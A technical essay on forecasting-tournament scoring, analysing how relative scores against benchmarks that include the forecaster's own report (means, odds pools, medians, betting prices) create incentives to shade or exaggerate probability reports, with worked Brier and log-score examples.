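Aitchison and colleagues give an example of how much a dissenting forecaster can contribute. They tested combinations of five AI forecasters on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 ranked third by its own accuracy, but it was the hardest member of the best five-forecast team to replace because its forecasts had less in common with those of the other leading models. Removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The scale uses a log score, so the Brier formula doesn't give the exact penalty Grok 4 would have received. Still, a benchmark that includes a forecaster's own forecast penalizes the kind of disagreement that made Grok 4 useful to the team.

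This is the reverse of a common worry that relative scores reward people for disagreeing with the crowd. In the discussion under a forum post on tournament incentives that Sempere co-wrote, one participant feared that forecasters would come to think "I get more points if I disagree with the crowd" and move away from the median. Another replied that a proper scoring rule should prevent this in the long run.

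The worry comes from confusing a belief that differs from the crowd's with a report that does. An honest forecaster expects a higher relative score when their belief is further from the others' mean, since the expected score is proportional to (p − m)². In the same discussion, a developer at Cultivate Labs, the company behind the Good Judgment Open forecasting site, defended this feature on the grounds that it sends people to questions where they think they can improve the crowd's forecast. But once a forecaster has formed a belief, exaggerating how far it is from the crowd's forecast lowers their expected score under either benchmark.

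Exaggerating hurts a forecaster's expected score more when the benchmark includes their own forecast. In the crowd of ten, raising the report from 70% to 80% worsens the expected score by 0.0100 with a leave-one-out benchmark and by 0.0153 with a self-inclusive one. Lowering it to 60%, which is far more than the best shift, worsens the expected score by only 0.0045 with the self-inclusive benchmark. Some people may still misunderstand the score and exaggerate, as the forum participant feared, but this would be against their own interest.

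### When the others' reports are hidden

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the others' mean, but many organisers hide the crowd forecast until a question closes, so the forecaster has to guess. Under the Brier score, the best report depends on the others' mean only through its expected value, even if the others know something the forecaster doesn't.

Let M be the others' unknown mean report. Expanding the relative score and taking expectations, the terms that contain the forecaster's report are

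−(1 − w²)r² + 2(1 − w)[p + w × (expected M)]r.

This is largest when

best report = [p + w × (expected M)]/(1 + w),

which is the earlier formula with the expected mean in place of the known one. Uncertainty about M changes the expected score, but it does so by the same amount for every report.

The result also holds if M is related to the outcome. Expanding the squares gives only one term that contains both M and the outcome x, −2(1 − w)Mx, and that term does not contain r. How much the others know therefore affects the forecaster's expected score but not what they should report.

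For example, suppose a forecaster who believes 70% faces one other person, who has excellent information and will report 55% if the event is going to happen and 5% if it is not. The forecaster expects this report to average 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5% = 40%, so the best report is again 60%. The forecaster now expects to lose to the benchmark, scoring −0.0694 on average with an honest report and −0.0619 with a report of 60%. The gain from shading is still 0.0075.

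The formula uses the forecaster's belief before they see the others' reports. If the site showed them the other person's 55%, they would know that the event was going to happen. Both p and m would change, and the formula would apply to the new values.

A forecaster who can't see the others' reports must also estimate them. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example with one well-informed forecaster and three "rookies". Everyone starts at 50%. After seeing her evidence, the well-informed forecaster puts the probability at 80%, while each rookie will end up at either 70% or 30%. A rookie's report averages 58% if the event happens and 42% if it doesn't. The well-informed forecaster therefore expects the others' mean to be 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42% = 54.8%, which is much closer to 50% than her own 80% is.

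If her benchmark were the Brier score of the mean of all four reports, her best report would be (0.80 + 0.25 × 0.548)/1.25, or about 75%. She should move her report toward the starting point even though she has seen no one else's forecast, because she expects people with weaker evidence to have moved less from it.

Witkowski and colleagues use the example to make a different point, about a payment rule under which the others' reports determine how heavily the forecaster's own error counts. She expects the weight on her error to be about 0.60 if the event happens and 0.45 if it does not, because the rookies tend to report higher numbers when the event is going to happen. Her best report is therefore about 84.3%, higher than her belief of 80%. The rule would reward truthful reporting if she could learn nothing about the outcome from the others' reports. A self-inclusive mean is simpler because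 the others' reports shift the benchmark without changing the weight on the forecaster's own error.

### Why contests cause exaggeration instead

Research on competition among forecasters often finds a distortion in another direction. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about their score under a proper rule but also want to beat a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe. They examined both rivals who report honestly and rivals who also compete. They noted that the exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident to anyone who takes the reports at face value.

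This doesn't contradict the result about shading, because the forecasters have different goals. In Lichtendahl and Winkler's model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, the forecaster receives a bonus for being the best as well as a payment based on the score. The bonus depends only on who comes first, whereas the relative score depends on how far the forecaster finishes above or below the benchmark.

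A second example from Witkowski and colleagues separates the two goals. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and her rival reports 90%. If she is honest, she beats the rival only when the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she beats the rival whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%.

Now suppose she wants the highest expected relative score against the mean of the two reports. Her best report is (0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90)/1.5, or about 83.3%, with an expected score of 0.0033. A report of 91% would have a slightly negative expected score, because it goes past the rival's report. In this example, she would report above 80% under either goal, but maximizing her expected score means stopping well short of the rival's 90%, while the other goal requires going past it.

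Even a small bonus for winning can outweigh the incentive to shade. If the forecaster receives her relative score plus a bonus b for beating the rival, reporting 83.3% has an expected payoff of 0.0033 + 0.2b. Reporting just above 90% has an expected payoff of roughly 0.8b, because its expected relative score is about zero. The exaggerated report is better once b exceeds about 0.0056, which is less than the gain from shading in the 70%-against-40% example. In many cases, a leaderboard prize added to a relative score will therefore probably influence the report more than the score does.

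Some contestants respond to prizes in this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict a college basketball tournament. He modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the strongest forecaster in a winner-take-all contest may prefer to move toward the others rather than exaggerate. A more moderate report makes a forecaster's total score less variable, which helps someone who is ahead protect their lead, while an extreme report makes it more variable, which helps someone who is behind.

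Their main example has one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and rivals who know nothing and report 50%. Each event has one outcome with a 90% chance. If the informed forecaster always reports 90% for that outcome, her total Brier loss is lower than her rivals' when the outcome occurs in more than 70% of the events. If she reports 70%, more than 60% is enough. Monroe and colleagues prove that with at least 32 such events, reporting 70% gives her a better chance of winning than reporting close to the true probability, as long as her rivals report roughly what they believe.

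This hedging resembles shading but differs in cause and size. In their example, the informed forecaster moves halfway to her rivals regardless of how many there are, whereas shading shrinks as the crowd grows. If a forecaster believes 90% and the others all report 50%, she maximizes her expected score relative to a self-inclusive mean by reporting 86.4% in a crowd of ten and 89.6% in a crowd of a hundred. Shading also makes the score less variable. In the two-person example, the scores if the event does and does not happen differ by 0.30 for the honest report and 0.20 for the shaded one. A cautious forecaster would value that reduction, but the formula for the best report does not account for it.

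*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) analyses another reason to stay near the consensus, which is that professional forecasters want clients to think they are well informed. Clients who assume that forecasts are honest will try to infer the private evidence behind each one. A forecaster looks most skilled if that evidence seems to have matched the truth exactly, so they have a reason to report a number closer to what everyone already believed. Once clients anticipate this, the forecaster can no longer mislead them by shading the forecast, and can credibly convey only part of what they know.

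Marinovic and colleagues combine this concern for reputation with a contest to be the most accurate. Forecasts are too conservative when reputation matters more, too extreme when the contest matters more, and honest only when the two incentives balance. Neither incentive requires a benchmark that includes the forecaster's own report, so the closeness of published forecasts to the consensus is not by itself evidence that such a benchmark caused it. A better test would compare similar forecasters under self-inclusive and leave-one-out benchmarks, with the same prizes and audience, and check whether the difference shrinks as the crowd grows.

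## The log score and crowds near 0% or 100%

Under the Brier score, a forecaster in a crowd of a hundred should shift their report 1/101 of the way from their true belief toward the others' mean, wherever the forecasts lie. Under the log score, the best shift also depends on how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%. If the forecaster believes 50% and the others average 2%, their best report is about 45%, compared with 49.5% under the Brier score. If the forecaster believes 2% and the others average 50%, they should barely shift their report under the log score.

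### Deriving the best report

The benchmark is again the mean A = wr + (1 − w)m, and the expected relative log score is

p ln(r/A) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − A)].

The slope of an expected log score at a forecast q is (p − q)/[q(1 − q)], and A moves by w for each unit of r. The forecaster's own slope and the benchmark's therefore balance when

(p − r)/[r(1 − r)] = w(p − A)/[A(1 − A)].

If w is small, r is close to p and A is close to m, which gives an approximate formula for the shift:

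r − p ≈ w(m − p) × p(1 − p)/[m(1 − m)].

The first part, w(m − p), is roughly the Brier shift. The last factor is specific to the log score and is above 1 when the crowd's forecast is closer to 0% or 100% than the forecaster's belief is, and below 1 when it is farther away.

The exact condition has a simpler form in terms of *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The slope of ln r − ln A is 1/r − w/A, which equals (1 − w)m/(rA). The corresponding expression for "no" is (1 − w)(1 − m)/[(1 − r)(1 − A)]. At the best report, p times the first equals 1 − p times the second, so

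[r/(1 − r)] × [A/(1 − A)] = [p/(1 − p)] × [m/(1 − m)].

At the best report r, the odds of r times the odds of the crowd forecast equal the odds of the forecaster's belief p times the odds of the others' mean m. So if the report raises the crowd's odds above the odds of m by some factor, the forecaster should report odds below those of p by the same factor. The product of the report's odds and the crowd's odds always rises with r, so there is exactly one best report, and it lies between p and m.

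When the forecaster believes 50% and the crowd forecast is 2%, the best report is 45.0%. This report raises the crowd forecast to 2.43%, which multiplies the crowd's odds by 1.22. Dividing the forecaster's own odds of 1 by 1.22 gives 0.82, or a probability of 45.0%. The approximate formula gives 43.9%, which is slightly too low because even a weight of 1% noticeably moves such a small crowd forecast.

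Shading raises the expected relative score by 0.42%, from 1.168 to 1.173. This percentage gain is about forty times as large as the gain under the Brier score in a crowd of the same size.

### Why small probabilities matter so much

The log score responds to percentage changes in a probability. If the event happens, lowering a forecast from 2.48% to 2.43% worsens the score by about as much as lowering one from 50% to 49%, because both changes remove about 2% of the original forecast.

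A forecaster with 1% of the weight can easily cause such a change. An honest report of 50% contributes half a percentage point to the crowd's 2.48%, or about a fifth of the total. Cutting the report by a tenth, to 45%, therefore cuts the crowd's probability by about a fiftieth.

The log score distorts the report much less in the reverse case, where the forecaster believes 2% and the others average 50%. A small change in the report barely affects the crowd's log score but has a large effect on the forecaster's own, so the best report is 2.04%, compared with 2.48% under the Brier score. The Brier shift is about half a percentage point in both cases, while the log shift is 5 points in the first case and 0.04 in the reverse case.

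The distortion grows as the crowd's forecast approaches zero. If the others average 0.1% instead of 2%, the forecaster who believes 50% should report about 23%. This is more than halfway from 50% to the others' mean, and a shift this large can't happen under the Brier score.

If all the others report exactly 0%, the benchmark A is wr, so r/A is 1/w for any report r above zero. In a crowd of a hundred, where w is 1/100, the forecaster gets a relative score of ln 100, or about 4.6, if the event happens, whether they reported 50% or 0.001%. If it does not happen, a lower report scores better. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the smallest positive number the organiser allows, whatever they believe.

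Under the Brier score, a forecaster who cannot see the others' mean needs only its expected value, but under the log score the range of possible values matters too. Suppose the others' mean is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, regardless of the outcome. The forecaster who believes 50% should now report 44.0%, a little lower than when the mean was certain to be 2%, because the benchmark's score is much more sensitive to their report when the others' mean is 1%.

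The best report also depends on what the other forecasters know. If they will average 3% when the event is going to happen and 1% when it is not, the best report is 46.5%. The benchmark's sensitivity to the forecaster's own report matters mostly when the event happens, and in that case the others average 3%.

### Questions with more than two outcomes

Some questions have several possible answers, such as which of three candidates will win. Let p_x, r_x and m_x be the belief, the report and the others' mean for outcome x, and let A_x = wr_x + (1 − w)m_x. Raising r_x slightly changes the expected relative score at the rate

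p_x(1/r_x − w/A_x).

At the best report, this rate is the same for every outcome, because otherwise the forecaster could gain by moving probability from one outcome to another. Simplifying the bracket as before gives the condition

r_x(wr_x + (1 − w)m_x) is proportional to p_x m_x.

*Keeping punters log-happy* (2013), a blog post about betting markets, derives nearly the same condition for bettors whose stakes set the odds. Its equation has an extra term because the bettors' beliefs partly follow the market. That term should be zero when beliefs are fixed, but the printed coefficient makes it nonzero, apparently because of an algebra error.

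For example, suppose a forecaster believes three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and one other person reports 20%, 30% and 50%. Under the log score, the forecaster's best report is 46.2%, 35.2% and 18.6%. This overstates the second candidate's chances by about five points, even though the two people agree about that candidate. The forecaster moves some of the points taken from the first candidate to the second because the log score gives little reward for moving them all to the third, whom the forecaster considers unlikely to win. Under the Brier score, the best report is 46.7%, 30% and 23.3%, which matches the forecaster's true belief about the second candidate.

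### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

The large distortion near 0% and 100% comes from combining the log score with a plain mean. Many researchers instead combine forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is called the *odds pool* here. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of a meteorologist who trusts three weather models equally, and the models' probabilities that a hurricane will hit Miami are 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35%, while the odds pool gives 30.7%. For yes-or-no questions, the odds pool is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and that of the "no" probabilities, then rescaling the two to sum to 100%.

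With an odds pool, the logarithm of the crowd's odds is a weighted mean:

ln[A/(1 − A)] = w ln[r/(1 − r)] + (1 − w) ln[m/(1 − m)],

where m is now the odds pool of the others' reports. The logarithm of the odds has slope 1/[q(1 − q)], so a small change in r moves A by w × A(1 − A)/[r(1 − r)]. The slope of the expected relative log score is then

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, and the crowd forecast A is a weighted average in log odds that gives the forecaster's report weight w. If the forecaster is scored on their log score minus the crowd's, the derivative of their expected score with respect to r is (p − r)/[r(1 − r)] − (p − A)/[A(1 − A)] × wA(1 − A)/[r(1 − r)] = [(p − r) − w(p − A)]/[r(1 − r)].

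The benchmark's sensitivity, 1/[A(1 − A)], has cancelled. The slope is zero when

r = (1 − w)p + wA.

This equation is exact, but A depends on r, so solving for r takes a few rounds of trial and error. The same condition held for the Brier score and the mean.

The table gives the best report in a crowd of a hundred when the other ninety-nine people all report the same number.

| Belief | Others' report | Brier score, mean | Log score, mean | Log score, odds pool |
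|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 69.70% | 69.74% | 69.70% |
| 50% | 2% | 49.52% | 45.03% | 49.52% |
| 10% | 2% | 9.92% | 9.66% | 9.92% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.48% | 2.04% | 2.47% |

In the middle of the scale, the choice of score and pool hardly matters. In the second row, switching from the mean to the odds pool removes about nine tenths of the distortion. A lone 50% raises an odds pool at 2% only to 2.08%, while it raises the mean to 2.48%. An organiser who fears that people will tone down their warnings to a confident crowd should prefer the odds pool, although in the last row it produces more shading than the mean does.

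The difference is smaller when the forecasts are closer together. Suppose one forecaster believes the probability is 20% and the only other forecaster reports 10%. Under the log score, the first forecaster's best report is about 15.8% with the mean and 16.4% with the odds pool. Reporting these values instead of 20% improves the expected relative score by 49% with the mean, from 0.0090 to 0.0135, and by 27% with the odds pool, from 0.0121 to 0.0154.

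### Matching the pool to the score

The mean paired with the Brier score leads to the same condition as the odds pool paired with the log score because each pool matches its score in a sense that Neyman and Roughgarden define. For a forecast q, let g(q) be the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not. For the Brier score, g(q) is 2q − 1. For the log score, it is ln q − ln(1 − q), the logarithm of the odds.

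The matched pool is the forecast A for which g(A) is the weighted mean of the individual values of g. With the others already pooled into m, this means

g(A) = wg(r) + (1 − w)g(m).

The matched pool is the mean for the Brier score and the odds pool for the log score. Neyman and Roughgarden call this method *quasi-arithmetic pooling*. They show that the matched pool always exists for yes-or-no questions if the proper score is continuous. With more than two outcomes, it may not exist for some scores, but it does for the Brier and log scores.

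The formula for the best report follows for any smooth score. The slope of an expected proper score is again (p − q)k(q), and k is also the slope of g. A small change in r therefore changes g(r) at the rate k(r) and g(A) at the rate wk(r), so it moves A at the rate wk(r)/k(A). The slope of the expected relative score is

(p − r)k(r) − (p − A)k(A) × wk(r)/k(A) = k(r) × [(p − r) − w(p − A)],

which is zero when r = (1 − w)p + wA. The function k drops out, so the scoring rule affects the best report only through the value of A.

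Neyman and Roughgarden also prove a result that explains where the incentive comes from. In their setup, an agent receives a score for a single forecast and hires several experts, paying each one their own score multiplied by their weight. Submitting the matched pool of the experts' forecasts guarantees the agent a higher profit than any other report does. This profit is the same whatever happens, and it is positive unless the experts all agree.

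This profit is the gap between the pool's score and the weighted average of the experts' scores. For the Brier score, it is the spread. For the log score, it is minus the logarithm of the sum of two geometric means, one of the "yes" probabilities and one of the "no" probabilities. With the earlier reports of 40% and 90%, the profit is 0.17, which gives the guaranteed Peer score of +17.

Including a forecaster in a matched pool therefore gives

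relative score = (1 − w) × [S(r) − S(m)] − penalty for disagreement,

where S is the score and the penalty, as under the Brier score, does not depend on the outcome.

If the pool doesn't match the score, the gap between the pooled forecast's score and the average individual score depends on the outcome. When one person reports 20% and another reports 10%, the log score of their mean is better than the average of their log scores by 0.059 if the event happens, but by only 0.002 if it doesn't. With the odds pool, the gap is 0.010 in both cases. Disagreement improves the mean's score most when the less likely outcome occurs, which gives the person at 20% an extra reason to report a lower number.

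### Bettors who move the price

The log score also describes how a gambler's money grows. The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for sizing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that if a Kelly bettor acts on a probability r and the market's probability is A, their wealth is multiplied by r/A if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − A) if it does not. The logarithm of this multiplier is the relative log score, with the market price as the benchmark.

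They also show that when everyone bets this way, the price that balances the bets is the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' probabilities. A trader who owns a share w of the money therefore faces a self-inclusive benchmark, wr + (1 − w)m. If that trader accounts for their own effect on the price, their best bet follows the log-score formula exactly.

Suppose two people each put $50 into a betting pool. One believes an event has a 20% chance, and the other bets as if it were 10%. If the first person bets according to their true belief, they stake $10 on "yes" and $40 on "no", while the other stakes $5 and $45. The pool then has $15 of its $100 on "yes", so the price is 15%. The first person ends up with $66.67 if the event happens and $47.06 if it does not.

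The first person does better by betting as if the chance were 15.8%. They now stake $7.90 on "yes" and $42.10 on "no". Like any large buyer, they get a better price by buying less, and the price of "yes" falls to 12.9%. They end up with $61.23 if the answer is "yes" and $48.34 if it is "no". They accept a smaller prize in return for a smaller loss in the more likely case, and their expected log growth rises from 0.0090 to 0.0135.

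Beygelzimer and colleagues exclude this behaviour by assuming that traders are "price takers", who ignore any effect they have on the price. The benchmark is then fixed from the trader's point of view, so the trader does best by betting on their true belief. The assumption is reasonable for a trader with a tiny share of the money, but it becomes less reasonable as the trader succeeds, because winning increases both their wealth and their influence on the price.

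The assumption affects what their main theorem guarantees. The theorem says that, over any series of questions, the market price's total log loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/w_i), where w_i is the trader's starting share of the wealth. With a hundred traders who start equally rich, the market's total loss is at most 4.6 higher than the best trader's. The proof uses only the fact that no trader can end up with more than all the money, so the theorem still holds when traders shade. But the theorem then compares the market with the probabilities the traders bet on, which may be less accurate than their beliefs.

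Shading in a market resembles a common form of caution, betting only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Many gamblers do this because, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains, the expected gain falls quickly if they have overestimated their advantage. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that betting a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as making the full Kelly bet with the probability λp + (1 − λ)A. The bettor in the $50 example is in effect betting 41% of the Kelly amount at the final price. In the case of 50% against 2%, a bettor with 1% of the money should bet about 90% of the Kelly amount. Bettors who influence the price therefore have a reason to bet less even if they are sure of their belief.

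The incentive reverses if people share the profit from a common investment, as it did when Peker rewarded forecasters for the accuracy of the crowd average. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that invests according to the mean of its members' forecasts. Every member wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the group's wealth, but they disagree about the probabilities. If a member believes 20% and the only other member reports 10%, the first should report 30% to make the mean 20%. If the same person were instead competing against the mean, they should report 15.8%.

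### Scoring forecasters as if they were betting

Several scoring systems treat forecasts as bets. Metaculus based its April 2021 tournament scoring system on what it called the "incentive-compatible Kelly betting rule". The Kelly rule rewards honest forecasts if the forecaster cannot move the price, but not if the price includes their own forecast.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes a contest in which the price includes each competitor's forecast. The method evaluates models whose forecasts change over time, such as forecasts of a team's chance of winning a basketball game in progress. It simulates bets between the models using the Kelly rule and treats each model's bankroll as a measure of its credibility. In one example, Alice's and Bob's models have the same average Brier score, but Alice's wins $9.45 from Bob's because it reaches the same probabilities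 sooner.

At the start of the game, Bob's model gives a probability of 80% and Alice's gives 50%. Each has $50, so the price is 65%, and Bob bets $21.43. If this were the only bet and Bob believed the 80%, he would do better to enter 71.9%. That would lower the price to 61% and raise his expected log growth from 0.054 to 0.066. This incentive does not matter when a researcher runs the contest on finished models that nobody designed to win it. It would matter if modellers submitted their own forecasts and cared about the final ranking.

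Johnstone examined a similar contest in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007). He compared the Kilgour–Gerchak rule to Kelly betting at fixed odds set by an outside market, then replaced that market with one formed by the forecasters, as in *parimutuel* betting, where the winners divide the pool. The new rule is not proper, but Johnstone found that near-honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium "under realistic conditions". In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

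If the market price is the wealth-weighted mean, the log-score formula indicates that we can reasonably expect near honesty only if each forecaster has a small share of the money and the price is not much closer to 0% or 100% than their belief. A small share alone is not enough, as the case of 50% against 2% shows.

In *Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus* (2021), Johnstone and three co-authors prove that each trader's incentive to "hedge or fudge" disappears when the market contains enough forecasts. For a log-wealth bettor in a wealth-weighted pool, the number required depends heavily on the price. If the bettor believes 50% and the others are at 2%, the pool needs almost 600 equally rich bettors to keep the bettor's report within one percentage point of their belief, compared with about 50 under the Brier score.

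An organiser who wants to keep the betting format can also remove the incentive by changing what the contest rewards. If two bettors act on r₁ and r₂ at the same price A, the difference in their log growth when the event happens is

ln(r₁/A) − ln(r₂/A) = ln r₁ − ln r₂.

The price cancels whether or not the event happens, so a contest that rewards each bettor's log growth minus the average log growth of the others is rewarding the bettor's log score minus the others' average log score. This is the Kilgour–Gerchak rule with the log score, and honest reporting is the best strategy even though the bettors set the price themselves.

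## Medians

Every report moves a mean or an odds pool, so a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd always has some reason to shade. A median depends only on the one or two reports in the middle. If the number of forecasters is odd and the others' reports are fixed, no report scores better than the honest one, although a forecaster in the middle can do equally well with many other numbers. The incentive to shade returns when the number is even, because the median is then the mean of the two middle reports. When forecasters can't see each other's reports, the best report can even be farther from the crowd than the forecaster's belief is.

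### An odd number of forecasters

Take the scored forecaster out of an odd crowd and an even number of people remain. Let L and U be the two middle reports among those people, with L the lower one. Adding the forecaster's report r then gives one of three medians:

- L, if r is below L
- r itself, if r is between L and U
- U, if r is above U

The median benchmark equals r when r is between L and U, so the relative score is zero whatever the outcome. When r is outside that range, the benchmark is the nearer endpoint. Under the Brier score, the expected relative score is then (U − p)² − (r − p)² if r is above U and (L − p)² − (r − p)² if r is below L.

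Suppose the forecaster's belief p is above U. A report between L and U earns zero. A report below L is farther from p than L is, so its expected score is negative. The benchmark is fixed for reports above U, so the best of these is p. Its expected score is (U − p)², which is positive, so reporting p is the unique best choice. The same reasoning applies in reverse if p is below L.

If p is between L and U, an honest report earns zero. Any report above U is farther from p than U is, and any report below L is farther from p than L is, so both lose on average. An honest report is therefore optimal, but so is every other report from L to U.

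The proof uses only the fact that the expected Brier score gets worse as a forecast moves away from the forecaster's belief in either direction. This is true of every strictly proper score for yes-or-no questions, so the result also covers the log score. The relative score is therefore proper, but not strictly proper, when the others' reports are fixed.

A forecaster who has to guess L and U should also be honest, provided they think those numbers are unrelated to the outcome. Honesty is at least as good as any other report for every possible L and U, so it is at least as good on average. The uncertainty also removes most ties, because a dishonest report does as well as an honest one only if both fall between L and U, and a forecaster who can't see the other reports can rarely be sure of that.

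### Metaculus's 2022 tables

Metaculus (2022) illustrated its tournament scoring with an invented question about whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2021. The tables use the relative log score, and the median includes the forecast being scored.

On the second day, forecaster A is at 10%, B is at 90% and C is at 25%, so the median is C's own 25%. The Games took place, so A scores −0.92 for that day, B scores 1.28 and C scores zero. C would have scored zero for any report from 10% to 90%.

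C's forecast strongly affects the other two scores. If C had reported 80%, B's score would have fallen to 0.12 and A's to −2.08. A forecaster in the middle of a small crowd therefore sets the benchmark for everyone else without lowering their own score. If they want one rival to finish below another, they can choose their forecast accordingly.

On the first day, only A and C have forecasts, at 10% and 20%, so the median is 15%. The median of two forecasts is their mean, so the incentive to shade applies in full. If C believes 20% and A's report is fixed, C's best report is the 15.8% already worked out for the log score. If A believes 10% and C's report is fixed, A's best report is about 12.5%. In another of the essay's examples, one forecaster is alone on the first day and reports 30%. The median equals that forecaster's own report, so any number would score zero.

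By contrast, the Relative score in the current FAQ from Metaculus leaves the scored forecaster out of the median. C's benchmark on the second day would then be 50%, the midpoint of 10% and 90%. C's report of 25% would score −0.69 instead of zero, and a report of 80% would have scored +0.47. Either the calculation changed after 2022 or one of the two descriptions simplifies it. The FAQ's version gives C a reason to be accurate, while the version in the tables gives C none. (The tables use a plain median, whereas the site's Community Prediction gives newer forecasts more weight.)

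### An even number of forecasters

When the crowd has an even number of people, the forecaster is joined by an odd number of others, so one of those others has the middle report. Let m be that report, and let U now be the next report above it. If the forecaster's report r is between m and U, then m and r are the two middle reports and the median is (m + r)/2. Raising r above U has no further effect on the median, which stays at (m + U)/2.

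Suppose the forecaster's belief p is above m. If they report a value between m and U, the median is the mean of that report and m. Under the Brier score, they should therefore shade their report a third of the way from p to m, as in any crowd of two, which gives them an expected score of (p − m)²/3.

If p is above U, they have another option. An honest report leaves the median at (m + U)/2, which they can no longer move, and has an expected score of [p − (m + U)/2]². The two options are equally good when

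(p − m)/√3 = (p − m) − (U − m)/2,

which gives p − m = (U − m)(3 + √3)/4, or about 1.18(U − m). A forecaster whose belief is closer to m than this should shade, and one whose belief is farther away should be honest. The same rule applies below m, with the next report down in place of U.

The table shows the choice when m is 50% and U is 54%.

| Belief | Best report from 50% to 54% | Its expected score | Expected score if honest | Best report overall |
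|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 52% | 0.00030 | 0.00023 | 52% |
| 54% | 52.7% | 0.00053 | 0.00040 | 52.7% |
| 54.5% | 53% | 0.00068 | 0.00063 | 53% |
| 55% | 53.3% | 0.00083 | 0.00090 | 55% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.00280 | 0.00640 | 60% |

The forecaster's best report jumps at a belief of about 54.7%. Just below that point they should report 53.2%, and just above it they should report what they believe. A report between those two numbers is never optimal.

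A forecaster who disagrees strongly with the crowd has nothing to gain from shading when the benchmark is a median, because their report is too far out to affect it, whereas with a mean the gain grows with the square of the disagreement. The largest possible gain with a median is (U − m)²/12, for a forecaster whose belief is U. This gain depends on the distance between neighbouring reports in the middle of the crowd and is only 0.00013 in this example.

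Under the log score, the cutoff also depends on where the reports lie. Suppose the forecaster believes 20% and the others' middle report, m, is 10%. The forecaster should shade their report to 15.8% if the next report up, U, is above about 18%, and report 20% if it is lower. At this cutoff, the belief is 1.25 times as far from m as U is, close to the ratio of 1.18 under the Brier score.

Cleaning the Glass, a basketball site whose crowd prediction is a self-inclusive median, recomputes that median every hour, so the number of forecasters can switch between odd and even while a question is open. According to its FAQ, users can't do better than to predict 70% for an event with a 70% chance. If other users' reports stay fixed, this is correct when the number of forecasters is odd and slightly wrong for some users when it is even. The site awards 10 points a day for each full point of Brier advantage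 over the crowd. With an even number of forecasters throughout and a 4-point gap between the two middle reports, shading could add at most 0.24 points over 180 days. With a 20-point gap, which is possible on a question with few forecasters, it could add 6 points. Someone who beat the crowd by 0.1 every day would earn 180 points over the same period, so shading is unlikely to change the leaderboard much.

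The organiser can remove the incentive to shade by using one of the two middle reports as the benchmark instead of their average. If the benchmark is always the lower one, it equals the forecaster's report clamped between m and the next report below m, so the proof for odd crowds applies unchanged. To avoid consistently pulling the benchmark downward, the organiser could toss a coin to choose between the lower and upper reports, since no report beats an honest one in either case.

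### Sealed reports from informed people

So far the other forecasters' reports have been fixed, or at least unrelated to the outcome. In practice those forecasters have information about the outcome, so their reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen. A forecaster who can see the reports can update their belief and then treat the reports as fixed, but this isn't possible if the reports are sealed.

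In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the community median for part of each tournament question to prevent copying. It had calculated that a simple bot repeating the median would have come first in one of its tournaments and won about 15% of the prize money. In the Olympics example, the median is hidden on the first two days, so C could not have known that every report from 10% to 90% would score zero.

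To find the best sealed report in an odd crowd, consider a very small change in r. If the forecaster's report is the median, the benchmark moves with it and the relative score stays at zero. If it isn't, the benchmark stays where it is and only the forecaster's own score changes. A small change therefore matters only when the forecaster is not the median. The slope of the expected relative Brier score is

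2 × P(not the median) × [P(event, given not the median) − r],

where P stands for probability. At the best report,

r = P(event, given that r is not the median).

Both sides of the condition contain r, because the report affects the chance of being the median, so solving for r can take some trial and error. The condition is the same for the log score, since that score differs only in how heavily it weights small errors near r.

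Suppose a scored forecaster and two others predict an event that initially has even odds. Each of the other two independently receives a signal, which is high with probability 0.8 if the event will happen and 0.4 if it will not. Each then reports 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 66.7%, after a high signal and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, after a low one. The scored forecaster has separate evidence and believes the probability is 60%.

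Any report between 25% and 66.7% is the median when the other two receive different signals. It is not the median when their signals match. The signals match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if the event will happen and 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if it will not. The chance of the event, given that the forecaster is not the median, is therefore

(0.6 × 0.68)/(0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.52) = 0.408/0.616 ≈ 66.2%.

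This is the best report. The forecaster expects the others' reports to average only 51.7%, so they should move away from that average. They should move toward it, and report 57.9%, if they are scored against a mean that includes their own forecast.

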